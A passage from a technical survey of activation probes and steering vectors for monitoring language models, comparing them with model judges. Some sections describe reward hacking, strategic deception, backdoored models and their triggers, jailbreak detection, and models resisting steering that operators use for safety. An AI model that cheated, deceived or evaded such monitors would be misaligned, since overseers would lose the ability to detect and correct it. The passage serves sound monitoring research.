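The similarity $K_M$ is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth $\beta$. The matrix $M$ determines how much a difference in each direction adds to the distance. It starts as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance. The coefficients $c_i$ are found by solving linear equations that make the predictor reproduce the training labels, so this step needs no gradient descent. The paper calls this step kernel ridge regression, which usually also adds a small constant to the equations so that the predictor doesn't fit mistaken labels exactly.

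The second step finds out which directions the predictor relies on. The gradient $\nabla \hat f(x_i)$ points in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest at $x_i$. Multiplying each gradient by its own transpose and averaging over the training set gives the average gradient outer product, or AGOP, which becomes the new $M$:

$$M \leftarrow \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \hat f(x_i)\,\nabla \hat f(x_i)^\top$$

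For any direction $u$ of length 1, $u^\top M u$ is the average of $(u \cdot \nabla \hat f(x_i))^2$, so it is large where the prediction changes a lot. The method then refits the predictor with the new $M$ and repeats both steps for a set number of rounds. For example, if there are two training activations and their gradients are $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, the AGOP is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

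In the next round, a difference of 1 in the first number counts as a distance of 3, while a difference of 1 in the second still counts as 1.

Squaring lets the method find concepts that a difference in averages would miss. Suppose a concept is present at both ends of a direction and absent in the middle. The two classes then have the same average, and gradients such as $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$ cancel when added. Their outer products don't cancel, because each contributes 9 to the same entry of $M$.

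The eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues, which Beaglehole and colleagues call concept vectors, are the perpendicular directions along which the prediction varies most. To classify a text, they project its activation at each layer onto that layer's concept vectors, join the results into one list and pass it to a final predictor, which can be a linear regression or another recursive feature machine. With one concept vector per layer, the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B give a list of 32 numbers, compared with 131,072 in the activations themselves. If the final predictor is a linear regression, the finished detector is again a weighted sum of activations, now from many layers, and the nonlinear fitting only chooses the directions. The method can work with as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept.

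### Probes against language-model judges

HaluEval is a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. Beaglehole and colleagues trained detectors on its question-answering examples, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. In a second test, they reused the directions learned from those examples to detect hallucinations in general. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

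| Detector | Question answering | General |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machines at each layer, another to combine them | 93.8 | 83.7 |
| Recursive feature machines at each layer, linear regression to combine them | 93.7 | 84.6 |
| Logistic regression at each layer and to combine them | 93.5 | 81.8 |
| Logistic regression on the best single layer | 92.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 60.0 | 76.8 |
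| GPT-4o as judge | 65.2 | 65.2 |

The best detector beat GPT-4o by almost 29 points on question answering. Very little of that lead came from using recursive feature machines, since logistic regression on one layer scored within a point of them. More of it probably came from labels, because the detectors were trained on examples from HaluEval itself, while the judges had only a prompt. A classifier trained this way learns what the benchmark's creators counted as a hallucination, along with any quirk that happens to separate true answers from false ones, such as length or phrasing.

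Results on the general test suggest that some of the 92.8% was specific to question answering. An earlier method that flagged almost nothing scored 67.3% there, so the single-layer logistic probe, at 71.0%, was barely better than flagging nothing, and it did worse than asking Llama directly. Performance dropped much less when layers were combined, which is a stronger argument for the method than its lead over GPT-4o. GPT-4o's two scores are also identical, including their margins of error, so one of them may be a copying mistake.

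The judge, GPT-4o, came out in May 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it, so the probes' 29-point lead over it is no evidence that probes beat today's judges. But Llama-3.1-8B is about as old, and better activations from a newer model might help the probes too.

The detectors' lead over GPT-4o varied widely on other benchmarks. On FAVA, another hallucination test, the best detector scored 68.4% and GPT-4o 66.9%, a difference well within the margins of error. For three more benchmarks, Beaglehole and colleagues report F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most of the positive cases and most of its alarms are correct. On TruthGen, a test of truthfulness, the best probe got 0.909 and GPT-4o 0.899, although GPT-4o may have had an advantage because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote many of the answers. On ToxicChat, the best probe got 0.754 and GPT-4o 0.544, but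 a small model trained for that benchmark got 0.772. On AgentHarm, which contains harmful requests to AI agents, the best probe got 0.850 and GPT-4o only 0.127. GPT-4o's low score may reflect a mismatch between the prompt and the benchmark's labels more than an inability to recognise harm.

Ivanova and colleagues compare monitors of a model's written reasoning more fairly. Their judge is the newer GPT-5.2, which reasons before it answers and, in one condition, also gets a few labelled examples. The probes still have a tuning advantage, because the settings for each are chosen by searching over 50 combinations.

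Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found that asking a model directly is a reasonable baseline when computing time doesn't matter, and that probes can do substantially better with enough training data. They also tried a hybrid, which gives the model a description of the monitoring task and then applies a probe to the resulting activations. The hybrid saves less computing time than an ordinary probe because the model has to process the description.

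### When the training data come from somewhere else

McKenzie and colleagues removed much of the probes' built-in advantage by training them only on messages invented by GPT-4o and testing them on six other collections, including medical notes, posts about mental health, conversations with tools and attempts to provoke harmful answers. They also strengthened the judges by trying four prompts for each prompted model and keeping the best, and by fine-tuning several smaller models on the same invented messages.

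The probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as judge models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Prompted judge models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best judge caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

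Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target collections improved the probes markedly, and with more examples the probes overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter judge. The invented messages remained useful even alongside 256 real ones. However, McKenzie and colleagues did not fine-tune the judges on the same examples, so they couldn't tell which kind of monitor benefits more. In their experiments and those on HaluEval, probes beat strong judges only when the probes had labelled data from the same source as the test.

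GPT-4o labelled the training and test data, so a probe could score well merely by reproducing GPT-4o's classifications of high stakes. Human annotators largely agreed with those labels, sometimes more than they agreed with one another, which reduces this concern.

Hand-written prompts exposed more specific weaknesses. The probe flagged a question about picking up a food order through an "emergency exit", but not when the word "emergency" was removed. Humour lowered the scores of dangerous requests, and a request to plan a trip to Barcelona partly hid a request for instructions on harassing people. In another prompt, the probe gave the word "jammer" a high score for stakes, but its attention weights favoured "research" and "purposes", so the overall score was low. The probe evidently still relied on telltale words despite the attempt to filter them out.

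### What the compute saving leaves out

McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes need about a million times less computation than language-model judges. By their estimate, an attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs 16,384 arithmetic operations per token, twice the number of values in an activation. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a judge with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, roughly 980,000 times as many as the probe. A judge with 70 billion parameters needs about 8.5 million times as many as the probe.

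Both figures assume that obtaining the activations takes no extra computation because the 70-billion-parameter model is already answering the user. They don't hold for an operator who wants to check text from another source, such as another company's model. That operator would have to run the text through Llama-3.3-70B to obtain activations, which takes 140 billion operations per token, nearly nine times as many as the 8-billion-parameter judge needs. The estimate also excludes the computation needed to train either monitor.

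Judges can also reuse earlier work, because a model caches intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed in a conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses this cache. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude assesses the safety of the conversation it has just had. Suppose the conversation has 2,000 tokens, and the instruction and verdict together have 70. At an estimated two operations per parameter for each token, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 10 trillion operations, compared with 290 trillion for a separate judge of the same size that read everything from the start. The probe would need 33 million. Reusing the cache means the judge needs about 300,000 times as many operations as the probe, instead of about nine million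 times as many, and the judge's computation no longer grows in proportion to the length of the conversation.

At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment with Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged. This figure measures agreement with another model, on a different task from the one McKenzie and colleagues studied, so it doesn't show which of the two methods is better.

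In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues studied how to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier with 2% of the main model's parameters, and needed almost no extra computation. A detector made by fine-tuning only the main model's last layer did much better, beating separate classifiers a quarter of the main model's size. In the high-stakes tests, probes matched judges with 11% to 17% of the main model's parameters, so the size of the judge a probe can replace seems to depend heavily on the task.

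Probe scores, which take little compute, can also be used to select conversations for a judge model that needs much more. McKenzie and colleagues ranked conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the middle of the ranking to a judge and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge scoring only 40% of the conversations, the combination did as well as that judge did alone on all of them. It did not beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter judge. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the doubtful cases lay in the middle of the ranking. If only one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the middle would be full of clearly low-stakes ones, and an operator would have to send the highest-scoring conversations to the judge instead.

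*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, 2026) describes a classifier that starts as a linear probe and can add terms that multiply activation values together. Each added term takes a little more computation, so the classifier uses the later terms only for ambiguous cases. In tests on harmful prompts with four models of up to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat small neural networks of its own size.

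### Deception and cheating

A judge can read only what a model writes, so saving money matters less when the text doesn't contain the evidence. Some models now work out more of their answers without writing the steps down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as a reason for Anthropic to put more effort into reading activations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

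Deception is the obvious case for probes, since a deceptive answer is meant to look honest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to recognise strategic deception, and McKenzie and colleagues cite this work as showing reliable detection across varied datasets. They also cite earlier work on truthfulness by Levinstein and Herrmann, who showed that one well-known set of probes failed simple tests of generalisation. A probe for lies is trained on examples labelled as lies, and these are usually staged. If the probe learns to recognise the staging, it will miss lies that were not staged.

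Reward hacking is cheating in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by copying the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of attempts by three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents. The paper's broad definition may partly explain the high rates. Its examples include copying a remembered solution word for word, but also reasoning about hidden tests, which a model might do without cheating.

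Goodfire found a direction associated with cheating by taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples. To check what the direction represented, the researchers looked for ordinary internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage described computers that manufacturers had designed to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use, and another described a machine-learning system that hid information it would need later. Neither resembles the code examples, so the direction seems to capture something more general than a coding style. But both passages only describe cheating, so a probe along this direction might also flag a model that discusses how to prevent cheating, or that notices a loophole and doesn't exploit it.

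According to Goodfire, its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that judges of written reasoning miss. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The claim is also hard to check because it requires other evidence that the missed cases were cheating. The word "know" in the title overstates the evidence, because a direction that is active during cheating could reflect either an intention to cheat or only a representation of cheating as the topic.

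### Single neurons as detectors

All these probes need labeled examples. In November 2026, Anthropic published a test of detectors that need none, because they use neurons the model already has. A neuron here is a unit in a layer's feed-forward step that adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream.

Researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons because one neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron adds to the output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, one neuron fires for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the Gospel of John, and it adds "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

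In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers used neurons to detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activate each one most, an automatic description of it and a readout of what it contributes to the output. The chosen neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One reason may be that a neuron with a clear output can still fire on otherwise unrelated texts. The "John" neuron, for example, fires on text about both hacking tools and Bible study, so a hacking-tool detector built on it would flag both. Neurons could still be useful for a new problem before anyone has collected training examples, although an operator would need some labelled text to set a sensible threshold.

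### Reading a direction and using it

In the LiSeCo experiments, more accurate probes were not always better for steering. Beaglehole and colleagues point out that the direction that best separates two classes can differ greatly from the direction that turns a member of one class into a member of the other. They find it surprising that the same vectors so often work for both detection and steering, and cannot explain it.

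An example with two numbers per activation shows the difference. Suppose English texts form a cloud around $(0, 0)$ and Spanish texts form one around $(4, 1)$, both with a standard deviation of 1 in the first number and 0.1 in the second. Moving from a typical English activation to a typical Spanish one means adding $(4, 1)$, which is mostly a change in the first number. The best linear classifier divides the difference in each number by that number's variance, which gives weights of $(4, 100)$, almost entirely on the second. Moving along those weights from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.04, 1)$ puts the activation well on the Spanish side of the classifier's boundary, but leaves it about four standard deviations from the centre of the Spanish cloud in the first number.

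*Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues (November 2026), tested steering on 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters that had backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Anthropic had earlier used six questions to build probes that catch such models. Steering along a direction built from the same questions suppressed the backdoors no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who suspects a backdoor wouldn't normally know the trigger.

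## Experiments with steering applied at every token

The backdoor experiment by Harabor and colleagues depended on a control that used random vectors of the same size as the steering vector. Almost any large change to the activations alters what a model writes, so a steering result is weak evidence without this control. With it, steering can show causation, whereas a probe establishes only a correlation. Steering changes the activations while the prompt and weights stay the same, so any systematic change in the text must come from the added vector. Even then, the model may not use that vector's direction when it isn't being steered.

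In the simplest experiments, every token gets the same push, whether or not the text needs correcting.

### Where the vectors come from

Activation addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, takes its vector from a single pair of prompts. Two prompts always differ in more than the intended property, and all of those differences end up in the vector. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024, averages over many pairs so that the accidental differences tend to cancel. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, write the vector as

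$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\right)$$

where $x_i^+$ is a prompt with the wanted property and $x_i^-$ is its counterpart without it. In the original experiments, the two prompts in a pair were the same multiple-choice question followed by different answer letters.

Some properties have no obvious opposite. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) steers towards fantasy stories with a vector made by averaging the activations of fantasy stories and subtracting the average for general text. The subtraction matters because activations share a large offset from zero, whatever the text is about. To see what a vector contained, the researchers listed the tokens it most resembled. Without the subtraction, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all gave "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive".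 With it, the fantasy vector gave "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". The researchers also built vectors for six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15 of GPT-J-6B, these vectors reached an average accuracy of 45.7% with the subtraction and 29.2% without it, but the subtraction did not help at every layer.

Another option is the first principal component of the differences between paired activations, which is the direction along which those differences vary most. Its sign is arbitrary, so researchers have to check whether adding or subtracting it strengthens the property. They can also use a probe's weights, as LiSeCo does.

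The examples used to compute a steering direction can matter as much as the formula. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to stop it repeating itself in mathematics problems. According to *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026), the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction. Astra had built the direction from short invented texts with and without repetition. This direction worked much better than one built from Qwen's own answers, probably because the invented texts differed in little besides repetition.

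### Choosing the layer and strength

Most researchers try several layers and strengths on validation data and keep the best pair. These values don't carry over between models. For their fantasy stories, Jorgensen and colleagues used a strength of 60 at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, but a strength of 3 at layer 25 of Llama-2 7B.

Scaling the push to the activation makes strengths easier to compare. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use $h \leftarrow h + a\|h\|w$, where $w$ has length 1, so $a = 0.1$ means a push one tenth as long as the activation. They then choose $a$ by its side effect, which they measure on a set $N$ of neutral sentences:

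$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_a(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the steered next-token probabilities $p_a$ depart from the unsteered ones $p_0$, and is 0 when the two are identical. Each direction gets the strength that brings this divergence, measured on neutral sentences, to the same small value. Otherwise, one direction can look better than another only because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker point out that directions matched this way may still disturb the model unequally on the task itself.

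Researchers usually steer at a layer in the middle or later part of the model. Sadeghi and Becker steer at about 44% of the depth, while *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) uses 75%.

Some concepts don't respond to steering at any layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a test, run without steering, of whether the model's output matrix can already decode a concept from an intermediate activation. The reasoning is that a steering vector affects the next token through that matrix, so a mean difference can't move a concept that the matrix can't decode. Across 24 families of concepts, the test separated the responsive ones from the rest. The continent of a place scored 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Concepts involving odd and even numbers scored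 below 0.05, and steering typically moved them by less than 0.01. A concept can also score low because the model stores it nonlinearly, in which case a small neural network could decode it even though a mean difference would fail.

### What contrastive activation addition changes

A steering vector built from multiple-choice questions and tested on more of them may have captured the answer letters instead of the intended property. Gao and colleagues checked this with NormBank, a collection of judgements about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built their vectors with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then kept the vectors fixed and changed which letter stood for which judgement. If A now stands for "expected", the vector for "expected" should push the model towards A if it captured the meaning, but still towards C if it captured the letter.

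Steering mostly moved the model's preference towards the target answer's original letter rather than its meaning. With the original lettering, the preference for the target rose by 4.63 on a logarithmic scale. With the five other letterings, the preference for the old letter rose by 3.00 to 4.13, while the shift towards the right meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect. When Gao and colleagues built the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen any answer options, the letter effect fell by 98%.

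This result didn't hold in every test. On judgements about everyday actions from another collection, the vectors followed the meaning of the answers more than the letter. The same was true for one of the four models, Qwen, in a fuller version of the NormBank test. A good multiple-choice score therefore doesn't show whether a vector has changed the model's choice of letter or its choice of meaning, and anyone who builds a vector this way should relabel the answers before trusting it.

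Letting the model write freely tests steering more directly than multiple-choice questions do. Gao and colleagues applied the published CAA vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (flattering the user or echoing the user's views) to two Llama-2 chat models, and had three judge models score 918 written answers. Human ratings of 180 answers agreed closely with the judges' scores. The hallucination vector worked on both multiple-choice questions and written answers. The refusal vector had a large effect on the choice between A and B but no clear effect on written answers. The sycophancy vector made written answers more sycophantic but moved the multiple-choice score slightly in the wrong direction.

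Multiple-choice benchmarks can also miss damage to the text, as Harabor and colleagues found. Such a benchmark usually compares the probabilities of a few letters at one position, while a written answer requires sampling hundreds of tokens in sequence. Suppose steering gives each token a 1% chance of ruining the text. A one-letter answer then has a 99% chance of being unharmed, but a 300-token answer has only about a 5% chance, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$.

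### Why too much strength breaks the text

Adding a steering vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation, and a single strength setting controls both. For example, adding a steering vector of length 10 to an activation of length 10 at right angles to it turns the activation by 45 degrees and increases its length to 14.1. If the activation has length 100, adding the same vector turns it by only 5.7 degrees and increases its length to 100.5. Activation lengths vary within a text, especially in the Gemma models, so a fixed strength steers some tokens far more than others.

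*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* separates the angle of activations from their length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Its experiments cover truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment datasets. Probes worked about as well on activations scaled to the same length, while probes given only the length did little better than guessing. The information about these properties therefore lies almost entirely in the angle.

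The researchers then turned activations to a chosen angle in two ways. Spherical steering rotates the activation and restores its original length. Matched addition calculates for each token how much of the vector to add to reach the same angle, and keeps the extra length. Both results point in the same direction. At large angles, spherical steering raised perplexity much more than matched addition did and did more harm to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Making the rotated activations 20% longer lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 at the largest angle, and the measures of the steered property changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

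One explanation in the paper is that when an activation's length is fixed, using more of it for the steered property leaves less for everything else. The geometry is consistent with this. Suppose an activation starts at right angles to the steering vector and has to reach a cosine of 0.7 with it. Spherical steering shrinks the part of the activation perpendicular to the vector to $\sqrt{1 - 0.7^2} = 0.71$ of its original size. Matched addition leaves that part unchanged and makes the whole activation 1.4 times longer.

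But most transformers rescale an activation before each layer processes it, so the next layer receives almost the same input whether or not the original length is restored. Length matters mainly because later layers add their outputs to the stream, and an output of a given size changes the direction of a short activation more than that of a long one. The experiments don't show which account is right, and neither account easily explains why restoring the original length made little difference with ordinary fixed-strength addition.

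Longer pushes also do disproportionate damage. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), Shafran and Geva derive an approximation for how much a push of strength $\alpha$ along $v$ changes the model's output distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^\top G\, v$$

The matrix $G$ measures how sensitive the output is to each direction at the current activation. The approximation closely matched measured changes for random directions over a wide range of strengths. For small pushes, the gain in the desired property grows in proportion to the strength $\alpha$, but the total disturbance grows in proportion to $\alpha^2$.

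The context also limits which tokens steering can make likely. Suppose steering raises a token's logit by 2. A token with a probability of 10% would rise to 45%, but one with a probability of 0.01% would rise only to 0.07%, and would need a logit increase of about 9 to reach 45%. Shafran and Geva found the same pattern in four models. At strengths that kept the text fairly fluent, 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were among the most likely 2.5% before steering. In Llama and Mistral, unlikely tokens gained much only at strengths that badly degraded the text, and in Gemma and Qwen they gained little even then. Steering in random directions gave the same pattern, so the limit seems to come mainly from the context.

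Moderate steering mostly selects among continuations that were already plausible without it. It can make a film review harsher, for example, because the review could plausibly continue in either a harsh or a mild tone. Introducing a subject that nothing in the prompt suggests requires steering so strong that the text usually becomes less fluent.

### Does the best detector also steer best?

A system that monitors and steers at the same time would be simplest if one direction did both jobs. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a family of directions that runs from a probe to a mean difference:

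$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two class averages, $\Sigma_W$ describes how much activations vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. At $\lambda = 0$, if the inverse exists, the formula gives the classical linear classifier, which puts little weight on noisy directions. As $\lambda$ grows, the noise has less effect and the result's direction approaches that of $\Delta\mu$. In the earlier example of English and Spanish clouds, $\lambda = 0$ gives $(4, 100)$, $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a direction close to $(2.7, 2.0)$, and a very large $\lambda$ gives nearly the direction of $(4, 1)$.

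Sadeghi and Becker measured detection and steering along the whole family of directions, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, with the side effect held constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was. For sentiment, a direction partway along the family steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference itself, but this advantage shrank or vanished when they used matching texts for detection and steering.

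Shafran and Geva explain why a good probe can be a poor lever. For small pushes, they write the change in the probability of a concept's words as a product of three factors:

$$\sigma_p(J v)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, J v)$$

The matrix $J$ converts a small change in the activation into a change in the logits. The vector $r$ has a 1 for each word that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other word. $\sigma_p$ and $\mathrm{Corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and correlation over the vocabulary, weighted by the current probabilities $p$.

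- Capacity, $\sigma_p(Jv)$, measures how much the push changes the logits at all.
- Responsiveness, $\sigma_p(r)$, equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ if the concept's words have a total probability of $q$. It is 0.5 at $q = 0.5$ and only 0.03 at $q = 0.001$, which is the limit that the context sets.
- Alignment, the correlation, measures whether the push favours the concept's words over others.

Training a probe does not select for capacity, responsiveness or alignment. The output is sensitive to few directions, typically the equivalent of 23 to 47 out of several thousand, and these change with the context. Probe directions had more capacity than random ones, but mean differences had 26% more capacity than probe directions. Low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%, while poor alignment could make a vector suppress the concept it was meant to promote. Shafran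 and Geva then trained "causal probes", which could use only high-capacity directions. These lost 3% of their detection accuracy but steered 17% to 118% better, depending on the model. The loss is worth accepting if the same direction must be used for both detection and steering.

The choice of where to steer raises the same problem. A transformer's attention step has several heads, which work in parallel and add separately to the residual stream. Inference-time intervention (Li et al., 2023) steers the heads where a probe is most accurate. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) used this method to steer towards correct answers on a set of mathematics problems, but accuracy fell from 40.8% to 23.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8% to 30.6% for Qwen3-4B.

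Their own method keeps the mean-difference directions but ranks the heads by their effect on the output. It compares the first tokens of correct and incorrect answers, then picks the heads that would most shift the output towards the first tokens of correct answers. This raised accuracy on grade-school problems by 16 points on average. The result is good evidence for choosing heads by their effect, but weaker evidence that steering improves reasoning, because the prompt had told the models to answer briefly without explanation. Correct answers tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", so the steering mostly got the models to show some working despite that instruction. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was usually at least as accurate, although the steered answers were 20% to 70% shorter.

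In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) found the same for long written answers. They picked attention heads by measuring how much each one contributes to the difference between two kinds of response, such as verse and prose. In three models, steering a few of these heads worked better for refusal, sycophancy and style than steering heads chosen with probes.

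*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a more complete failure of steering. It studies Ouro-RLTT, a looped model, which runs its 48 layers four times for each token. A probe applied to the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. Kirin then tried to steer the model toward correct answers, using directions chosen in seven ways, but none gave a consistent improvement. One trained vector raised the reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks.

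These steering tests were small, and the directions came from earlier probes rather than the one that scored 0.758. Probe weights alone can't explain the failure, because one of the seven directions was a mean difference. Correctness may be harder to steer than tone or language, since no single shift in wording makes the answer to a puzzle right. Steering helped Dutta and colleagues by prompting their model to show its working, but it couldn't help Ouro-RLTT that way because Ouro-RLTT already writes out its reasoning.

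Sadeghi and Becker found a similar limit with factual questions. Steering models towards "unknown" made them decline to answer more often. The rate rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where their wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where they kept repeating the same wrong answer. Steering rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, even when the model had given the right answer in another attempt.

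Sometimes one direction works for both detection and steering, as with LiSeCo's language probes and the concept vectors of Beaglehole and colleagues. Shone and Dunlap found that the output vectors of single neurons, which they also used as detectors, steered about as well as trained methods. Finding out whether a given direction will do both requires a steering test.

A system can also keep the two directions apart. Suppose a probe with weights $W$ sets a boundary $b$ on the weighted sum, and a different vector $v$ steers better. A push of

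$$\frac{b - W \cdot x}{W \cdot v}\, v$$

still lands exactly on the boundary, as long as $W \cdot v$ isn't zero. In the English and Spanish example, the boundary halfway between the clouds is at a weighted sum of 58. Starting from $(0, 0)$, the shortest push leads to about $(0.02, 0.58)$, which the probe accepts although it is unlike either language's activations. A push along the mean difference leads to $(2, 0.5)$, the midpoint between the two averages. It is more than three times as long, but it moves the activation towards real Spanish text. The guarantee for the probe's score is the same in both cases.

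### Resistance to steering

A vector that works at first may lose its effect during a long answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards an unrelated subject at every token. They took the vectors from sparse autoencoders and adjusted the strength of each until the models' first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. At that strength, the steering pulled answers off topic without making them incoherent.

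Llama-3.3-70B sometimes recovered while the steering was still on. In one example, it was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. A judge model gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75, although the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law from optics. Across 4,877 steered answers, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved in fewer than 1% of cases. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 answers without steering.

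A model may recover from steering without detecting the tampering in its activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than a steered model given the same text. The text alone can therefore trigger a restart, but it is a weaker explanation for why a steered model stays on topic afterwards. McKenzie and colleagues also compared the text that followed a real correction with text that followed an on-topic passage of the same length, under the same steering. The improvement was 2.1 times as large after the real correction, so recent on-topic words account for only part of the recovery.

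The researchers also found 26 autoencoder features linked to self-correction. Setting these to zero cut the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Instructing the model to stop and get back on track when it went off-topic raised the rate to 14.8%.

These figures count only explicit recoveries, so they miss cases where the model returns to the subject without comment. They also come from steering designed to spoil the answer, and steering towards politeness would leave less to correct. The difference between the 70-billion-parameter model and the smaller ones may reflect size, architecture or training, and five models are too few to tell which. Resistance to steering could protect a model against someone tampering with its activations, but it could equally undo steering that an operator uses to keep the model safe. A monitor has to check the whole steered answer, because a recovery can come after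 the first few sentences.

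## Experiments with steering applied only when needed

Conditional steering measures each activation to determine whether to change it and by how much, whereas constant steering changes the activations at every token. LiSeCo uses conditional steering for toxicity, sentiment and language. In January 2026, a team including Anthropic researchers applied the same idea to a chatbot's character, which is harder to define.

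### The Assistant Axis

Pre-training on large amounts of text teaches a language model to write in the voice of almost any character. Post-training then teaches it to play one character, a helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in activation space that measures how closely a model stays in that role. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

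They began with 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive. For each role, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five system prompts, and the model under study answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how it views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model sorted the answers into fully in role, partly in role and not in role. The researchers then averaged the activations over all the tokens of a role's successful answers to get its role vector. The model also answered the questions as itself, which gave a default Assistant vector. The axis at each layer is a difference between averages:

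$$v = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

The second term averages the vectors from answers that were fully in role.

A separate analysis, which did not single out the Assistant in advance, found a similar direction. The first principal component of the role vectors has evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The default Assistant lies almost at one end of this component, but well inside the range of roles on each of the next nine. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between the first component and the axis was above 0.71 in all three models.

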